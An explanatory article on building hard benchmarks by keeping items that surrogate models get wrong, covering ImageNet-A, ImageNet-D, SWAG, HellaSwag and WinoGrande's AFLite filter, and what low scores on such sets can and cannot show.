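# Building hard image test sets by keeping what surrogate models get wrong

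## Why test sets are filtered by model failure

A failure-filtered test set contains images or questions that existing AI models have answered wrongly. Its builders run a few chosen models on a much larger collection, discard whatever those models get right, and test other models on the rest. ImageNet-A (2019) applies this procedure to photographs from the web, and ImageNet-D (2024) to synthetic images from a text-to-image generator. Models score low on both sets. People have interpreted the low scores in several ways, and which interpretations hold up depends largely on how the items were selected.

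### Classifiers, accuracy and saturation

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and gives a numerical score to each of a fixed set of classes, such as "bench", "teapot" or "fire engine". Its prediction is the class with the highest score. Testing a classifier requires images that somebody has labeled with the right class. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the prediction matches the label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the label is among the five highest-scoring classes, which makes some allowance for photographs that show several things.

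A benchmark packages such a test so that different groups can compare their results. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives it four parts: a problem to solve, a standard dataset with separate training and evaluation images, a metric, and a public ranking of models. Most of what follows relies on ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million photographs that online workers sorted into more than 20,000 categories. An annual challenge that began in 2010 used 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million images. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for vision models, describes the challenge's fixed data splits and public leaderboard. Researchers in visual recognition still report top-1 accuracy on this 1,000-class version more often than any other figure, according to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026).

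*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning top-5 error on the challenge fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with roughly 5% for a trained person. The organisers then retired the classification track because it had little left to measure.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls this condition saturation and sets two requirements for it. The best models' scores must be statistically indistinguishable, and they must lie near the highest score that the benchmark seems to allow. The first requirement can be checked using the standard error of each score, which is about √(s(1 − s)/n) for a score s on n test items. If two models score 90% and 91% on 1,000 images, and the scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the gap is about 1.3 points, so a one-point gap could easily be chance.

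Akhtar and colleagues point out that models may saturate a valid benchmark simply because they have mastered the task. Anyone who responds to saturation by looking for harder images is therefore assuming that the old scores overstate what the models can do, or at least that the old test left out difficult cases that matter.

### A bench in a swimming pool

One image in *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) shows a bench in a swimming pool. Zhang and colleagues generated it by prompting Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, for a bench against that background, so its label is "bench". OpenAI's CLIP model scores how well a piece of text fits an image, and it can be used as a classifier by scoring a short caption for each class and choosing the best fit. The version of CLIP that they used classified this image as "swimming trunks".

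This picture illustrates most of the terms used in failure filtering. The bench image came from the *pool*, which is all the candidate images or questions that the builders have collected or generated. The background is a *nuisance*, an attribute that the builders vary while the object class is meant to stay fixed. A *surrogate model* is a model whose errors decide which items stay. Zhang and colleagues used four, including this version of CLIP. *Adversarial filtering* removes the items that the surrogates get right, and the *survivors* are the items left. The bench image survived because all four surrogates misclassified it, which makes it a *shared failure*. People then checked the remaining images before the set was complete.

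Ideally, Zhang and colleagues write, a hard test set would contain images that every tested model fails on. Nobody can run models that do not exist yet, so surrogate models stand in for them. A *target model* is one that took no part in the filtering and is tested only on the finished set. The targets for ImageNet-D include ordinary classifiers and vision-language models, which take an image together with text and answer in text.

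In one published example, CLIP labels a bench "swimming trunks". If CLIP had answered "bench", the image would have been left out of ImageNet-D, so its error is not a finding from testing on ImageNet-D. Only the target models' answers can provide such findings.

The word "adversarial" can also mislead. In machine learning it usually refers to inputs that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, often by changing an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial filtering selects images that surrogate models get wrong, without changing any pixels.

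A *shortcut* is a cue, such as background or texture, that predicts the label in training data but does not define the object. Photographs of swimming trunks, for example, presumably often show water and tiles. A model that has learned this association will do well on ordinary photographs of trunks but go wrong when the water surrounds something else, such as a bench, whose correct label does not depend on its setting.

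### From exam questions to images

The practice began with text. In March 2018, *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) released a set of school science questions, with a "Challenge Set" of those that two simple programs had both answered wrongly. The name came that August, when *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced "Adversarial Filtering" and used it to select the wrong answers for a multiple-choice test about what happens next in a video. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, applied the idea to images with ImageNet-A, which they describe as the first image dataset collected this way. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) gave a theoretical account of one such filter and ran it on several text datasets and on ImageNet. ImageNet-D followed in March 2024,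 using a pool of generated images. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, lists a growing number of vision benchmarks with similar filters: ImageNet-Hard in 2023, MMVP and NaturalBench in 2024, and benchmarks in 2025 that admitted only items all current models failed.

### Two reasons for keeping the failures

Builders give two reasons for filtering, and most of them give both.

The first reason is that easy items hide the differences between models. Clark and colleagues argued this about exam questions written for children, a large share of which can be answered by simple methods such as text search. The total score then mostly reflects those methods, researchers spend their effort on polishing them, and a rise in the total may come entirely from the easy questions, with no improvement on the hard ones. Hendrycks and colleagues, citing Recht and colleagues, similarly complain that ImageNet's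 test photographs tend to be simple, clear close-ups and may not represent the harder images that a model would meet in use.

Filtering helps a test separate models only if hard images replace the easy ones it removes. Suppose a test has 1,000 images and every current model gets 900 of them right. Of the other 100, model A gets 50 and model B gets 70, so they score 95% and 97%. Without the 900 easy images they score 50% and 70%, but the same 20 images separate them as before. A builder who has time to check 1,000 images by hand can instead fill the test with 1,000 hard images from a larger pool. If A and B keep up their rates, about 200 images will then separate them. This works only if the models get some of the hard images right. If every model scores close to zero, the test separates them no better than a saturated one does. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark stagnated when it cannot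 distinguish the top models even though they are not near the ceiling.

The second reason is that models may be solving the easy items by shortcuts. Le Bras and colleagues question whether models have learned "to solve a dataset rather than the underlying task". Hendrycks and colleagues use the standard example of cows, which tend to stand on green pasture in photographs, so a model can output "cow" largely from the grass. In text the cue is often style. Zellers and colleagues worried that when people write the answer options, they leave unintended patterns of wording that give away the correct one. In either case, a high score would overstate the skill the test is meant to measure.

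Researchers could remove the images of cows on grass themselves, but Le Bras and colleagues argue that people can only remove the cues they have thought of. A filter doesn't require anyone to name the cue. If a shortcut solves an item, a model that relies on the shortcut will get the item right, and the filter will remove it. The filter may well catch cues that no person would have noticed.

The argument gives good reason to expect fewer shortcut-solvable images in the filtered set, but no reason to think that shortcuts explain why the surrogates failed on the images that remain. The filter removes a cow on a pasture that the surrogates recognise from the grass. It may keep a cow on a beach because the sand misled them, but it may also keep a cow mostly hidden behind a fence, or a horse that somebody labelled "cow". It also removes every cow that the surrogates recognised from its head and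 legs, as one would want a model to do.

Why models fail on the kept images is central to the second reason, but it hardly matters for the first, as long as the labels are right and some models fail more than others.

### Three claims that a low score is meant to support

Once a set of survivors exists and target models have scored badly on it, the low accuracy can serve as evidence for three separate claims:

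- Models are weak on this kind of image.
- They fail on these images because they rely on shortcuts.
- Models that nobody has built yet will fail on them too.

Discussions of failure-filtered test sets often conflate different conclusions. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a benchmark score supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions, and that each additional conclusion brings assumptions of its own, which need their own evidence.

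The claim about weakness refers to a kind of image, such as benches in unlikely places. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's terms, a test score is a fair estimate of performance on a kind of image if the test items are independent of the models, drawn at random from all images of that kind, and numerous enough. Filtering keeps only the images that four particular models got wrong, so the survivors are not a random sample of benches in unlikely places. A model could get nearly all such benches right and still do badly on the ones that were kept. The *selection effect* is the part of an accuracy loss that comes from choosing items by model failure, regardless of what the items contain. Estimating it requires an *unfiltered control*, which is a random sample of the pool, with the same models tested on it under the same scoring. Some assurance that the labels are right is also needed, because a mislabeled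 image shows a fault in the dataset rather than a weakness in the models.

Supporting the claim about shortcuts requires changing the images. One test is to keep the bench, replace the swimming pool with a park, and see whether the answer changes to "bench". This has to be repeated on many images, alongside changes that ought not to matter, to measure how often the answer changes for no particular reason. The answer "swimming trunks" suggests a shortcut, since trunks and swimming pools go together, but a model might also miss a bench because it is small in the frame or because the generator gave it an odd shape, and then output whatever else fits the scene. Average accuracy, however low, does not distinguish between these explanations.

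The claim about future models concerns *transfer*, the extent to which the images that survive filtering are also hard for models outside the filter. Zhang and colleagues define a "transferable failure" as a shared failure of the surrogates that also leads to low accuracy in unknown target models. Both they and Hendrycks and colleagues regard transfer as a main merit of their test sets. Evidence of transfer has to come from target models, and it is stronger when they differ from the surrogates in both design and training data. A target that closely resembles a surrogate in both will probably make many of the same mistakes, so its failure adds little evidence. Models released after the test set provide the strongest evidence because they are closest to the unknown models in the claim. Freiesleben and Zezulka set a similar condition for predicting people's life outcomes, where one must show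 that the models were sufficiently diverse before concluding from many models' failures that a task has a fixed limit.

Some of the three claims can be true of an image when others are false. Suppose the generator had drawn something that most people would call a diving board, but the label had stayed "bench". Guo stresses that a model also counts as wrong whenever the label is wrong. Every competent model would fail on this image, now or in ten years, so the claim about future models would hold, but the image would be no evidence of weakness or of shortcuts. The opposite is also possible. The models of 2024 might really have confused benches with trunks because of the water, while a later generation with broader training data might not.

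## How the filters work in text benchmarks and in ImageNet-A

Filtering by failure requires a rule for what counts as a failure and for what to do with items the surrogates get right. SWAG rewrote the wrong answers until simple classifiers could no longer spot them. WinoGrande, a test of pronoun-like puzzles, had dozens of small classifiers answer each question and dropped the questions that most of them got right. ImageNet-A kept a photograph only if two image classifiers each got it wrong on all ten attempts. Because these rules keep different kinds of items, a low score on one set is not comparable to a low score on another.

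### Swapping the wrong answers: SWAG and HellaSwag

A SWAG question gives a video caption and the opening words of the next caption, then offers four endings. The right ending is the one that followed in the video. The wrong endings come from a language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word after another. These endings are easy to produce, but they have a distinct style, and a classifier might learn to recognise that style without learning anything about what happens in videos. Zellers and colleagues designed their filter to prevent this.

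Each caption has a pool of 1,023 generated endings, and the algorithm starts by assigning it nine of them. In each round, the algorithm randomly splits the captions 80% to 20% and trains a classifier on the larger part to tell real endings from generated ones. A generated ending is "easy" if the classifier scores it below the real one. For each caption in the smaller part, the algorithm replaces two easy endings with unused ones that the classifier scores higher. Each round uses a new split and a newly trained classifier, and the process ends when the classifier's accuracy stops falling. The output is the same set of captions, each with nine wrong endings that are hard to tell from the real one.

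Retraining makes the test stricter than a single pass would. If the substitutes share a new quirk, the next classifier can learn it, and the algorithm will then filter it out. Zellers and colleagues therefore call a dataset adversarial for a model if the model does badly on a held-out item even after training on all the others.

The surrogates were four small models that used only surface features, such as sentence length, word choice and the order of common words. For the first 100 rounds the filter used only the simplest model, which barely changed the accuracy of all four combined. When the filter added the other three, combined accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowd workers then read each caption with the real ending and five of the nine generated ones, and threw out generated endings that were gibberish or better than the real one. The remaining wrong endings are fluent and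 on topic but often absurd. For example, in one of them a man who has just poured egg batter into a pan stirs the dough "into a kite".

The best model that Zellers and colleagues tested scored 59.2%, against 88% for people. Then BERT, a Google language model first trained on books and Wikipedia, reached over 86%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated how in *HellaSwag*. When they hid the caption and showed BERT only the endings, its accuracy fell from 86.7% to 74.8%. When they also shuffled the words in every ending, it still scored 60.4%, compared with 25% for guessing. Evidently the endings still differed in style in ways that BERT could detect but the four small models could not, because a filter of this type removes only the patterns that its own surrogates can learn.

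HellaSwag repeats the procedure with BERT-Large, the bigger version of BERT, as the surrogate. On endings from SWAG's old generator, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, however long the filter ran, because too few of the candidates could pass for human writing. On endings from GPT, an early OpenAI language model, it fell below 30%. So the pool of candidates limits what the filter can achieve. Accuracy also rose with the length of the endings, because a longer text gives the generator more chances to make a detectable mistake. On a second source, how-to articles from the website WikiHow, accuracy levelled off at about 35% for endings of one sentence, 40% for two and 50% for three. HellaSwag uses two-sentence endings for this source.

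Right after filtering, people answered only 60% of the video questions correctly. Many generated endings had presumably fooled BERT because they were reasonable. Replacing such endings over several rounds raised human accuracy to 94%. BERT's accuracy rose too, so part of the difficulty the filter had created came from reasonable endings that were labeled wrong.

On the finished set, BERT-Large scored 47.3% and people scored 95.6%. The model that had led on SWAG dropped to 33.3%. Zellers and colleagues also tried weaker surrogates as filters on the WikiHow questions. BERT-Large scored 63% when the filter was the smaller BERT-Base, and its accuracy barely fell when the filter was SWAG's surface models.

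### Scoring each item by its predictability: AFLite and WinoGrande

SWAG's method needs a program that can generate endless substitutes, and it trains a new model in every round, which takes a lot of computation when the model is as large as BERT. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) filters questions that people wrote, for which no substitutes exist. Its algorithm, AFLite (short for lightweight adversarial filtering), deletes items instead of replacing them.

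WinoGrande imitates an older test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, whose questions come in near-identical pairs called twins. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", the word "it" means the trophy. In the twin, "small" replaces "large", and "it" means the suitcase. WinoGrande replaces the pronoun with a blank and offers the two nouns as options. Crowd workers wrote 77,000 such questions, and about 53,000 passed a check by other workers.

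The builders set aside 6,000 of these to adapt RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, to the task. They then used the adapted RoBERTa to convert each of the remaining 47,000 questions into a fixed list of numbers, its *representation*. AFLite works on these lists alone:

1. Draw 10,000 questions at random and train a linear classifier on them. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the list by a weight, adds up the results and chooses an option according to the total.
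2. Use it to predict the answers to all the questions outside the draw.
3. Do this 64 times with new draws.
4. Score every question by how often the classifiers predicted its answer, and delete the 500 highest-scoring questions among those with a score of at least 0.75.
5. Start again with the questions that are left. Stop when a round finds fewer than 500 questions to delete, or when too few remain to train on.

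The predictability score of question i is

score(i) = (correct predictions for i) / (all predictions for i),

where only classifiers that did not train on question i count. In the first round each classifier trains on 10,000 of 47,000 questions, so a given question sits outside about 50 of the 64 draws. Suppose 46 of those 50 classifiers get it right. Its score is 46/50 = 0.92, and AFLite deletes it unless 500 others score higher, in which case its turn will probably come in a later round. A question that 30 of the 50 get right scores 0.60 and stays, although the classifiers do better on it than a coin toss. By the end the score is much coarser: with some 12,300 questions left, each one collects only about 12 predictions, and nine correct ones are enough to reach the threshold.

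AFLite left 12,282 questions: 9,248 for training, 1,267 for development and 1,767 for the final test. One pair it flagged describes a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored the blocks because he found them "exciting" in one version and "dull" in the other. The positive word goes with the thing he loved and the negative word with the thing he ignored, so a model can answer by matching tone alone. Sakaguchi and colleagues treat this as an unwanted bias of the dataset. One could also argue that knowing that creatures enjoy what excites them is common sense. AFLite can't distinguish between the two because it detects only that the answer is predictable.

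To check the filter, the builders measured how far the representations of questions with answer 1 lie from those with answer 2. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It was 2.53 for the full set, 2.51 for a random subset and 0.12 after AFLite. The result for the random subset rules out the possibility that the divergence fell only because there were fewer questions. But the check uses the same RoBERTa representations as the filter, so a large fall was to be expected.

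#### What happened to the twins

The twins were meant to guard against word association. A model that links "suitcase" to some other word in the sentence, and so gives the same answer to both versions, gets one right and one wrong. But AFLite scores the twins separately and often deletes only one. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about a third of the filtered questions have lost their twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), a review of the test and its successors, puts the share at slightly over half. AFLite deletes the twin whose answer was predictable, so the association may well point to the wrong answer in the one that remains. A model that follows the association would then score below 50% on the unpaired questions, rather than the 50% it would score on complete pairs.

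#### Where the 79.1% comes from

RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test questions, and people scored 94.0%. RoBERTa had trained on 40,938 questions, most of which AFLite had removed as too predictable. When trained only on the 9,248 filtered training questions, it did no better than chance. Training on 10,234 questions from the unfiltered set was enough for 74.7% on the same test, so the smaller number of questions doesn't explain the drop.

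This result counts against the idea that AFLite removes shortcuts and leaves the real task. If RoBERTa had learned only shortcuts from the discarded questions, and the test questions contained none, training on the discarded questions should not have helped. Either many discarded questions were good examples of the task, or the test questions still contain patterns that a linear classifier cannot detect. Model scores have since risen, and *WinoWhat* (2025), which paraphrases WinoGrande sentences, cites a score of 87.5% for GPT-4.

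### AFLite on ImageNet

Le Bras and colleagues formally defined AFLite's goal as finding the subset of the data, of at least some minimum size, with the lowest "representation bias". For a given representation of the data and a family of classifiers that can use it, a subset's representation bias is the average accuracy these classifiers reach on items of the subset that they did not train on. Checking every subset is impossible, but the average accuracy can be written as a sum with one term per item, and each term is in effect the item's predictability score. Repeatedly deleting the items with the highest scores is therefore a workable approximation.

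Under that goal, any feature that predicts the label counts as bias, whether it is a shortcut, such as the grass behind a cow, or part of the animal, such as the cow's horns.

One experiment used artificial data to separate the shortcut from the task itself. The data points lay in concentric circles, so that no linear classifier could separate the classes, and 75% of the points had an extra feature that revealed the class. With the classes furthest apart, a linear classifier scored 83.5% before filtering and 50.7% after it, while a classifier able to draw curved boundaries went from 97.0% to 90.7%. AFLite could remove the shortcut and leave the task largely solvable because the data were designed so that anything a linear classifier could use was a shortcut.

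For ImageNet, Le Bras and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B7, then a leading image classifier, on a fixed 20% of the training images. They used its internal features, 2,560 numbers per image, as the representation and ran AFLite on the rest until 40% of ImageNet was left. EfficientNet classifies an image by applying a linear layer to these features. AFLite's linear classifiers use the same features, so they are close to an ordinary EfficientNet, and AFLite deletes more or less the images that an ordinary EfficientNet gets right.

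They then trained classifiers on the full data, on a random 40% and on the filtered 40%, and filtered the validation images too:

| Classifier | Full data | Random 40% for training | Filtered with AFLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.4% | 78.8% | 63.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 68.9% | 50.1% |

For EfficientNet-B7, having less training data accounts for 5.6 points of the drop. The other 15.3 points are the combined effect of filtering the training images and filtering the validation images, which the figures do not separate.

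Deleting images the model could already classify is enough to explain a drop of this size. EfficientNet-B7 gets 84.4 of every 100 validation images right. Deleting 60 of those leaves 24.4 right out of 40, or 61%, without any change in the model. The measured accuracy is slightly higher, at 63.5%. The comparison is rough because the model that scored 63.5% trained on other images, and the validation set may not have shrunk to exactly 40% of its original size.

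Le Bras and colleagues instead take the result as a sign that image classification is "far from solved" even within ImageNet. They note that the remaining images are more varied. The monarch butterfly images include a cocoon, and the chickadees, small North American birds, are in unusual poses. They also found that training on the filtered 40% gave a slightly better score on ImageNet-A than training on a random 40%, 10.4% against 8.5%. This is some evidence that the deleted images had led models to rely on misleading cues, though training on the whole of ImageNet gave 20.6%.

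On SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, their filtering lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 92.6% to 62.6%. Human accuracy was also lower on the questions that remained, falling from 88.1% to 77.8%. They concede that a model-based filter may throw out questions that are simply easy.

### Photographs that two classifiers never got right: ImageNet-A

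Hendrycks and colleagues first chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that confusing any two would be a serious error, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a candle. They wanted to avoid minor errors, such as mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They also left out rare classes, classes that tend to appear in the background, such as "valley", and classes often found in the same image, such as "bee" and "honeycomb".

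The candidate images came from websites where users label or tag their own pictures, mainly iNaturalist for animals and Flickr for objects. ImageNet's test set would have been too small, because filtering would have left some classes with no images.

The surrogates were two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, both trained on the 1,000-class ImageNet. The builders trained one further on the 200 classes and ignored the other's 800 unneeded outputs. Each version classified ten different crops of every photograph. The builders deleted a photograph if either version got any crop right. They also deleted it if either version gave the true class more than 15% confidence, so that near misses would not count as failures.

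Some mistakes were far more common than others, and images of Persian cats classified as lynxes could have dominated the test set. A second filter therefore kept at most 15 images for each confusion of one class with another. Finally, graduate students who had memorised the classes inspected the shortlist over several months and picked clear images that showed only one of the classes.

The dragonfly class shows how much each step removed:

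| Stage | Dragonfly images | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded from iNaturalist | 81,413 | |
| Left after the two ResNet-50s | 8,925 | 11.0% |
| Left after the limit of 15 per confusion | 1,452 | 16.3% |
| Chosen by hand | 80 | 5.5% |

About one downloaded dragonfly in a thousand ended up in the set. Over all 200 classes the set has 7,500 images.

The ResNet-50s failed completely on only 11% of the downloaded dragonfly pictures, and some of those will have been unclear or wrongly tagged. The 89% figure for the rest overstates how good the classifiers are, because a picture didn't count as a failure if even one crop was classified correctly by luck. Still, a classifier can score close to zero on the dragonflies in ImageNet-A and recognise the great majority of the dragonflies people photograph.

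The limit of 15 images per wrong answer also affects which mistakes appear in the dataset. A shortlist of 1,452 dragonflies must include at least 97 different wrong answers. ImageNet-A is therefore useful for seeing how many kinds of mistake are possible, but it is a poor guide to which ones are common.

Hendrycks and colleagues say the students could have picked hundreds more dragonflies with more time, so the hand selection didn't exhaust the clear pictures. But because the students chose the images by hand, the set reflects their sense of a good photograph as well as the failures of two classifiers.

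### How the design changes the meaning of a low score

| Dataset | Surrogates | What the filter keeps | Does it also filter training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | four surface models, retrained each round | 9 of 1,023 generated endings per caption | yes |
| HellaSwag | BERT-Large, retrained each round | 9 or 5 generated endings per context | yes |
| WinoGrande | 64 new linear classifiers each round, on RoBERTa's representations | 12,282 of about 47,000 questions | yes, but the unfiltered training set is also available |
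| AFLite on ImageNet | 64 new linear classifiers each round, on EfficientNet-B7's features | 40% of the images | yes |
| ImageNet-A | two ResNet-50s that stay fixed | 11% of the dragonflies, before the cap and the hand selection | no |

Hendrycks and colleagues note that text filters remove the easiest items, whereas theirs keeps only the hardest. WinoGrande keeps a question even if its classifiers are right 70% of the time, but ImageNet-A excludes a photograph if even one of its twenty crops is classified correctly.

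Suppose a pool has 1,000 images, and a target model gets 95% of the 600 easy ones right, 60% of the 300 middling ones and 10% of the 100 hard ones. The same model scores 76% on the whole pool, 47.5% if the easy images are removed, and 10% if only the hard images are kept. A low score after removing the easy images means that the model struggles with a sizeable part of the pool, whereas a model can score low on the hardest images and still be nearly perfect on everything else. Wrong labels probably also collect among the hardest images, which is why ImageNet-A depended so heavily on hand selection.

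SWAG and HellaSwag make easy questions harder by changing the wrong answers, instead of deleting the questions. The captions can be ordinary, and a low score means that the model cannot tell a real continuation from a machine-generated one. The difficulty depends on how convincing the generated continuations are.

The surrogates also differed in prior knowledge. SWAG's surface models were too simple to have learned much about the world, so when they picked the right ending, it was fair to suspect that the wording gave it away. ResNet-50 had already been trained on over a million labeled photographs, so it may well have identified the dragonfly in a deleted photograph by its wings. Of the filters described here, SWAG's original one has the best claim to have targeted shortcuts specifically, but it also missed the patterns that BERT later found.

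The last column of the table covers what the target models could learn before the test. If a filter also removes examples from the training data, a low score means that the model could not learn the task from what was left. The model may have relied on the deleted cues, or the remaining examples may have been too few or too odd to learn from, as RoBERTa's chance-level result on WinoGrande suggests. ImageNet-A does not filter the training data. Its target models learn from ordinary photographs with the usual backgrounds and poses, and are then tested on filtered images that look quite different. A low score can then reflect a shortcut that the model learned in training, or simply a kind of picture that it has rarely seen. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A, its accuracy on the remaining 20% stayed below 2%, so a few thousand such pictures were not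 enough to make up for their scarcity in the original training data.

AFLite can also filter a test set without changing the training data. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trains the linear classifiers only on training items and then uses them to score the test items. Each round removes every test item that reaches the threshold, with no limit on the number, and in most cases the first round removed more than half of the test items. One of the test sets was MNLI, which has the same task as SNLI but uses sentences from several genres, and where guessing gives about 33%. Most target models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test data, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest of 18 surrogates. The target models were trained on the same unfiltered training set for both tests,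 so the drop comes entirely from the choice of test items.

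## How ImageNet-D generates and selects its images

Zhang and colleagues generated their own pool of images for ImageNet-D, so they could choose the object and its surroundings separately. ImageNet-A was limited to existing online photographs. ObjectNet, an earlier test set, varied backgrounds and other factors in real photographs, but collecting them took 5,982 workers. Generating images instead requires a list of objects, a list of settings and computing time.

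### From a prompt to a labeled image

One image in ImageNet-D has the label "plunger" and the background "badminton court". To make it, Zhang and colleagues put the two terms into the template "A [category] in the [background]" and gave the resulting prompt to Stable Diffusion 2.1.

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. Its developers added random noise to training images and trained a network to predict that noise. To produce a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of many steps. A separate text encoder converts the prompt into lists of numbers that influence every step, so the picture gradually matches the words. The same prompt with different starting noise gives a different picture.

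The image gets the label "plunger" simply because that was the object in the prompt. The other two kinds of nuisance work in the same way, with their own templates:

| Template | What varies | With the words filled in | Number of options |
|---|---|---|---|
| A [category] in the [background] | background | A plunger in the badminton court | 468 |
| A [texture] [category] | texture | A freckled spatula | 47 |
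| A [category] made of [material] | material | A backpack made of leather | 32 |

The nuisances come from Broden, a dataset of labeled visual concepts. The objects are 113 classes that appear in both ImageNet and ObjectNet. Some combinations make ungrammatical prompts. For example, one image shows a "painted" ladle, and because "painted" counts as a material, the template taken literally gives "A ladle made of painted".

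#### How large was the pool?

Zhang and colleagues paired each of 113 objects with each of 547 nuisances, which gives 61,811 pairs. They do not state how many images they generated per pair. Their published dataset has folders for the three types of nuisance and for a set of questions, but none for the unfiltered pool of images.

Other figures from Zhang and colleagues give a lower limit on the pool's size. In a separate training experiment, they used 111,098 generated images that the surrogates had classified correctly. If those came from the same pool, it held at least 115,933 images, including the 4,835 in the finished set, or nearly two per pair. The material images suggest a slightly higher number per pair. The 573 in the finished set are all errors of one CLIP model that misclassified 6.25% of the material pool, so that pool must have held at least about 9,200 images, or 2.5 per pair.

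The finished set is therefore at most about 4% of the pool. It could be much less, because both calculations give only a minimum.

### Selection by shared failure

Zhang and colleagues define a shared failure as an image for which multiple models predict the wrong object label. For the final set they used four models. If C is the class in the prompt and f₁ to f₄ are the surrogates, an image x stays only if

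f₁(x) ≠ C, f₂(x) ≠ C, f₃(x) ≠ C and f₄(x) ≠ C.

A correct answer from any surrogate removes an image, but the surrogates do not have to agree on a wrong answer for an image to be kept. For example, one of the CLIP models labeled the plunger a "tennis racket", and the other three could have chosen any label except "plunger".

The builders considered eight surrogates and kept four:

| Type of model | Final surrogates | Candidates not used |
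|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | ViT-L/14, ViT-L/14-336px, ResNet50 | ResNet101, ViT-B/32 |
| Classifier trained on ImageNet's labels | ResNet50 | ViT-L/16, VGG16 |

The names describe the part of the model that processes the image. ResNet and VGG are convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image. ViT stands for vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and relates them to each other. "L" and "B" stand for the model sizes large and base, and the number after the slash is the patch width in pixels.

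Three of the four surrogates are CLIP models, and two of those are nearly identical because ViT-L/14-336px is a version of ViT-L/14 that takes larger images. If one of the pair misclassifies an image, the other probably will too, so failure by all four surrogates is weaker evidence that an image is generally hard than failure by four unrelated models would be.

To decide how many surrogates to use, Zhang and colleagues built trial sets from the shared failures of one to eight models and tested three other models on each set. These three models did worse as the number of surrogates rose, but the decline slowed after four. Adding a surrogate can shrink the set but never enlarge it, because an image is kept only if every surrogate gets it wrong. More surrogates therefore make the set harder but also smaller, unless the builders generate more images to compensate.

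The images that passed the filter then went to graduate students and crowd workers, who checked whether each one really showed its object.

### What the finished set contains

| Nuisance | Possible pairs | Images in ImageNet-D | Share of the set | Images per 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 52,884 | 3,764 | 78% | 7.1 |
| Texture | 5,311 | 498 | 10% | 9.4 |
| Material | 3,616 | 573 | 12% | 15.8 |
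| All | 61,811 | 4,835 | 100% | 7.8 |

A model's overall accuracy on ImageNet-D mostly reflects its accuracy on unusual backgrounds, which make up more than three quarters of the images. Backgrounds dominate largely because Broden supplied many more of them than textures or materials. Relative to the number of pairs, about twice as many material images as background images passed selection. This may be because materials are harder for the surrogates, because the builders generated more images per material, or because the generator drew materials less reliably.

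The images are also unevenly spread over classes and pairs. Classes average 43 images each, but a few have many more and many have only a few. At least about 92% of the pairs have no images in the final set.

Zhang and colleagues see this sparseness as a reason to try every pair, since nobody could have predicted which pairs would produce failures. That is a fair argument for a large pool, but the unevenness also affects the score. Top-1 accuracy counts every image equally, so classes on which the surrogates frequently failed influence it more than classes on which they rarely did. ImageNet-A reduced this problem by limiting each confusion to 15 images. Zhang and colleagues describe no such limit, so a single frequent confusion could account for a sizeable share of a class's images.

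### What generation changes

The size of the ImageNet-D pool is unknown, which matters because builders with a generator can keep making images until enough survive, however rare the failures are. A pool of photographs is limited by what people have uploaded. A set of 5,000 shared failures might come from 100,000 generated images or from 10 million, and the two sets could look much alike, even though the models' weakness would be serious in the first case and very rare in the second.

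Generating images also allows tests of combinations that rarely appear in photographs, such as a knitted backpack or a plunger on a badminton court. There are too few photographs of such combinations to test each object in hundreds of settings.

Labeling generated images also takes less work, but the labels can be wrong for a different reason. Someone who tags a photograph on a website has usually seen it, whereas a generated image gets its label from a prompt written before the image exists. The label therefore records what the prompt specified, which may differ from what the generator produced.

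How often the two differ depends on the prompt. Microsoft's catalogue page for the model, *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, says the model does poorly on prompts that combine several elements, such as "A red cube on top of a blue sphere". ImageNet-D's background prompts also combine two elements, although an object in a place is probably easier than two colored shapes in a fixed arrangement. Simple prompts can also go wrong. *Fake It Till You Make It* (2023) used ImageNet class names as prompts for Stable Diffusion and reports semantic errors and low diversity in the results.

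Even when a generator draws the right object, it may show most backpacks from the front or place most objects in the center of the picture. A test set made with one generator will share these patterns, and a target model could do badly because it has rarely seen images in that style. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier further on generated images that the surrogates had got right, and its accuracy on ImageNet-D rose from 8.6% to 27.9%. The same amount of extra training on ImageNet photographs raised it only to 10.4%. Some of the gain from generated images must come from seeing objects in unusual settings, because accuracy on ObjectNet's real photographs also rose, from 21.5% to 26.1%. But that gain is under 5 points, compared with 19 on ImageNet-D, and familiarity with Stable Diffusion's style may account for part of the difference.

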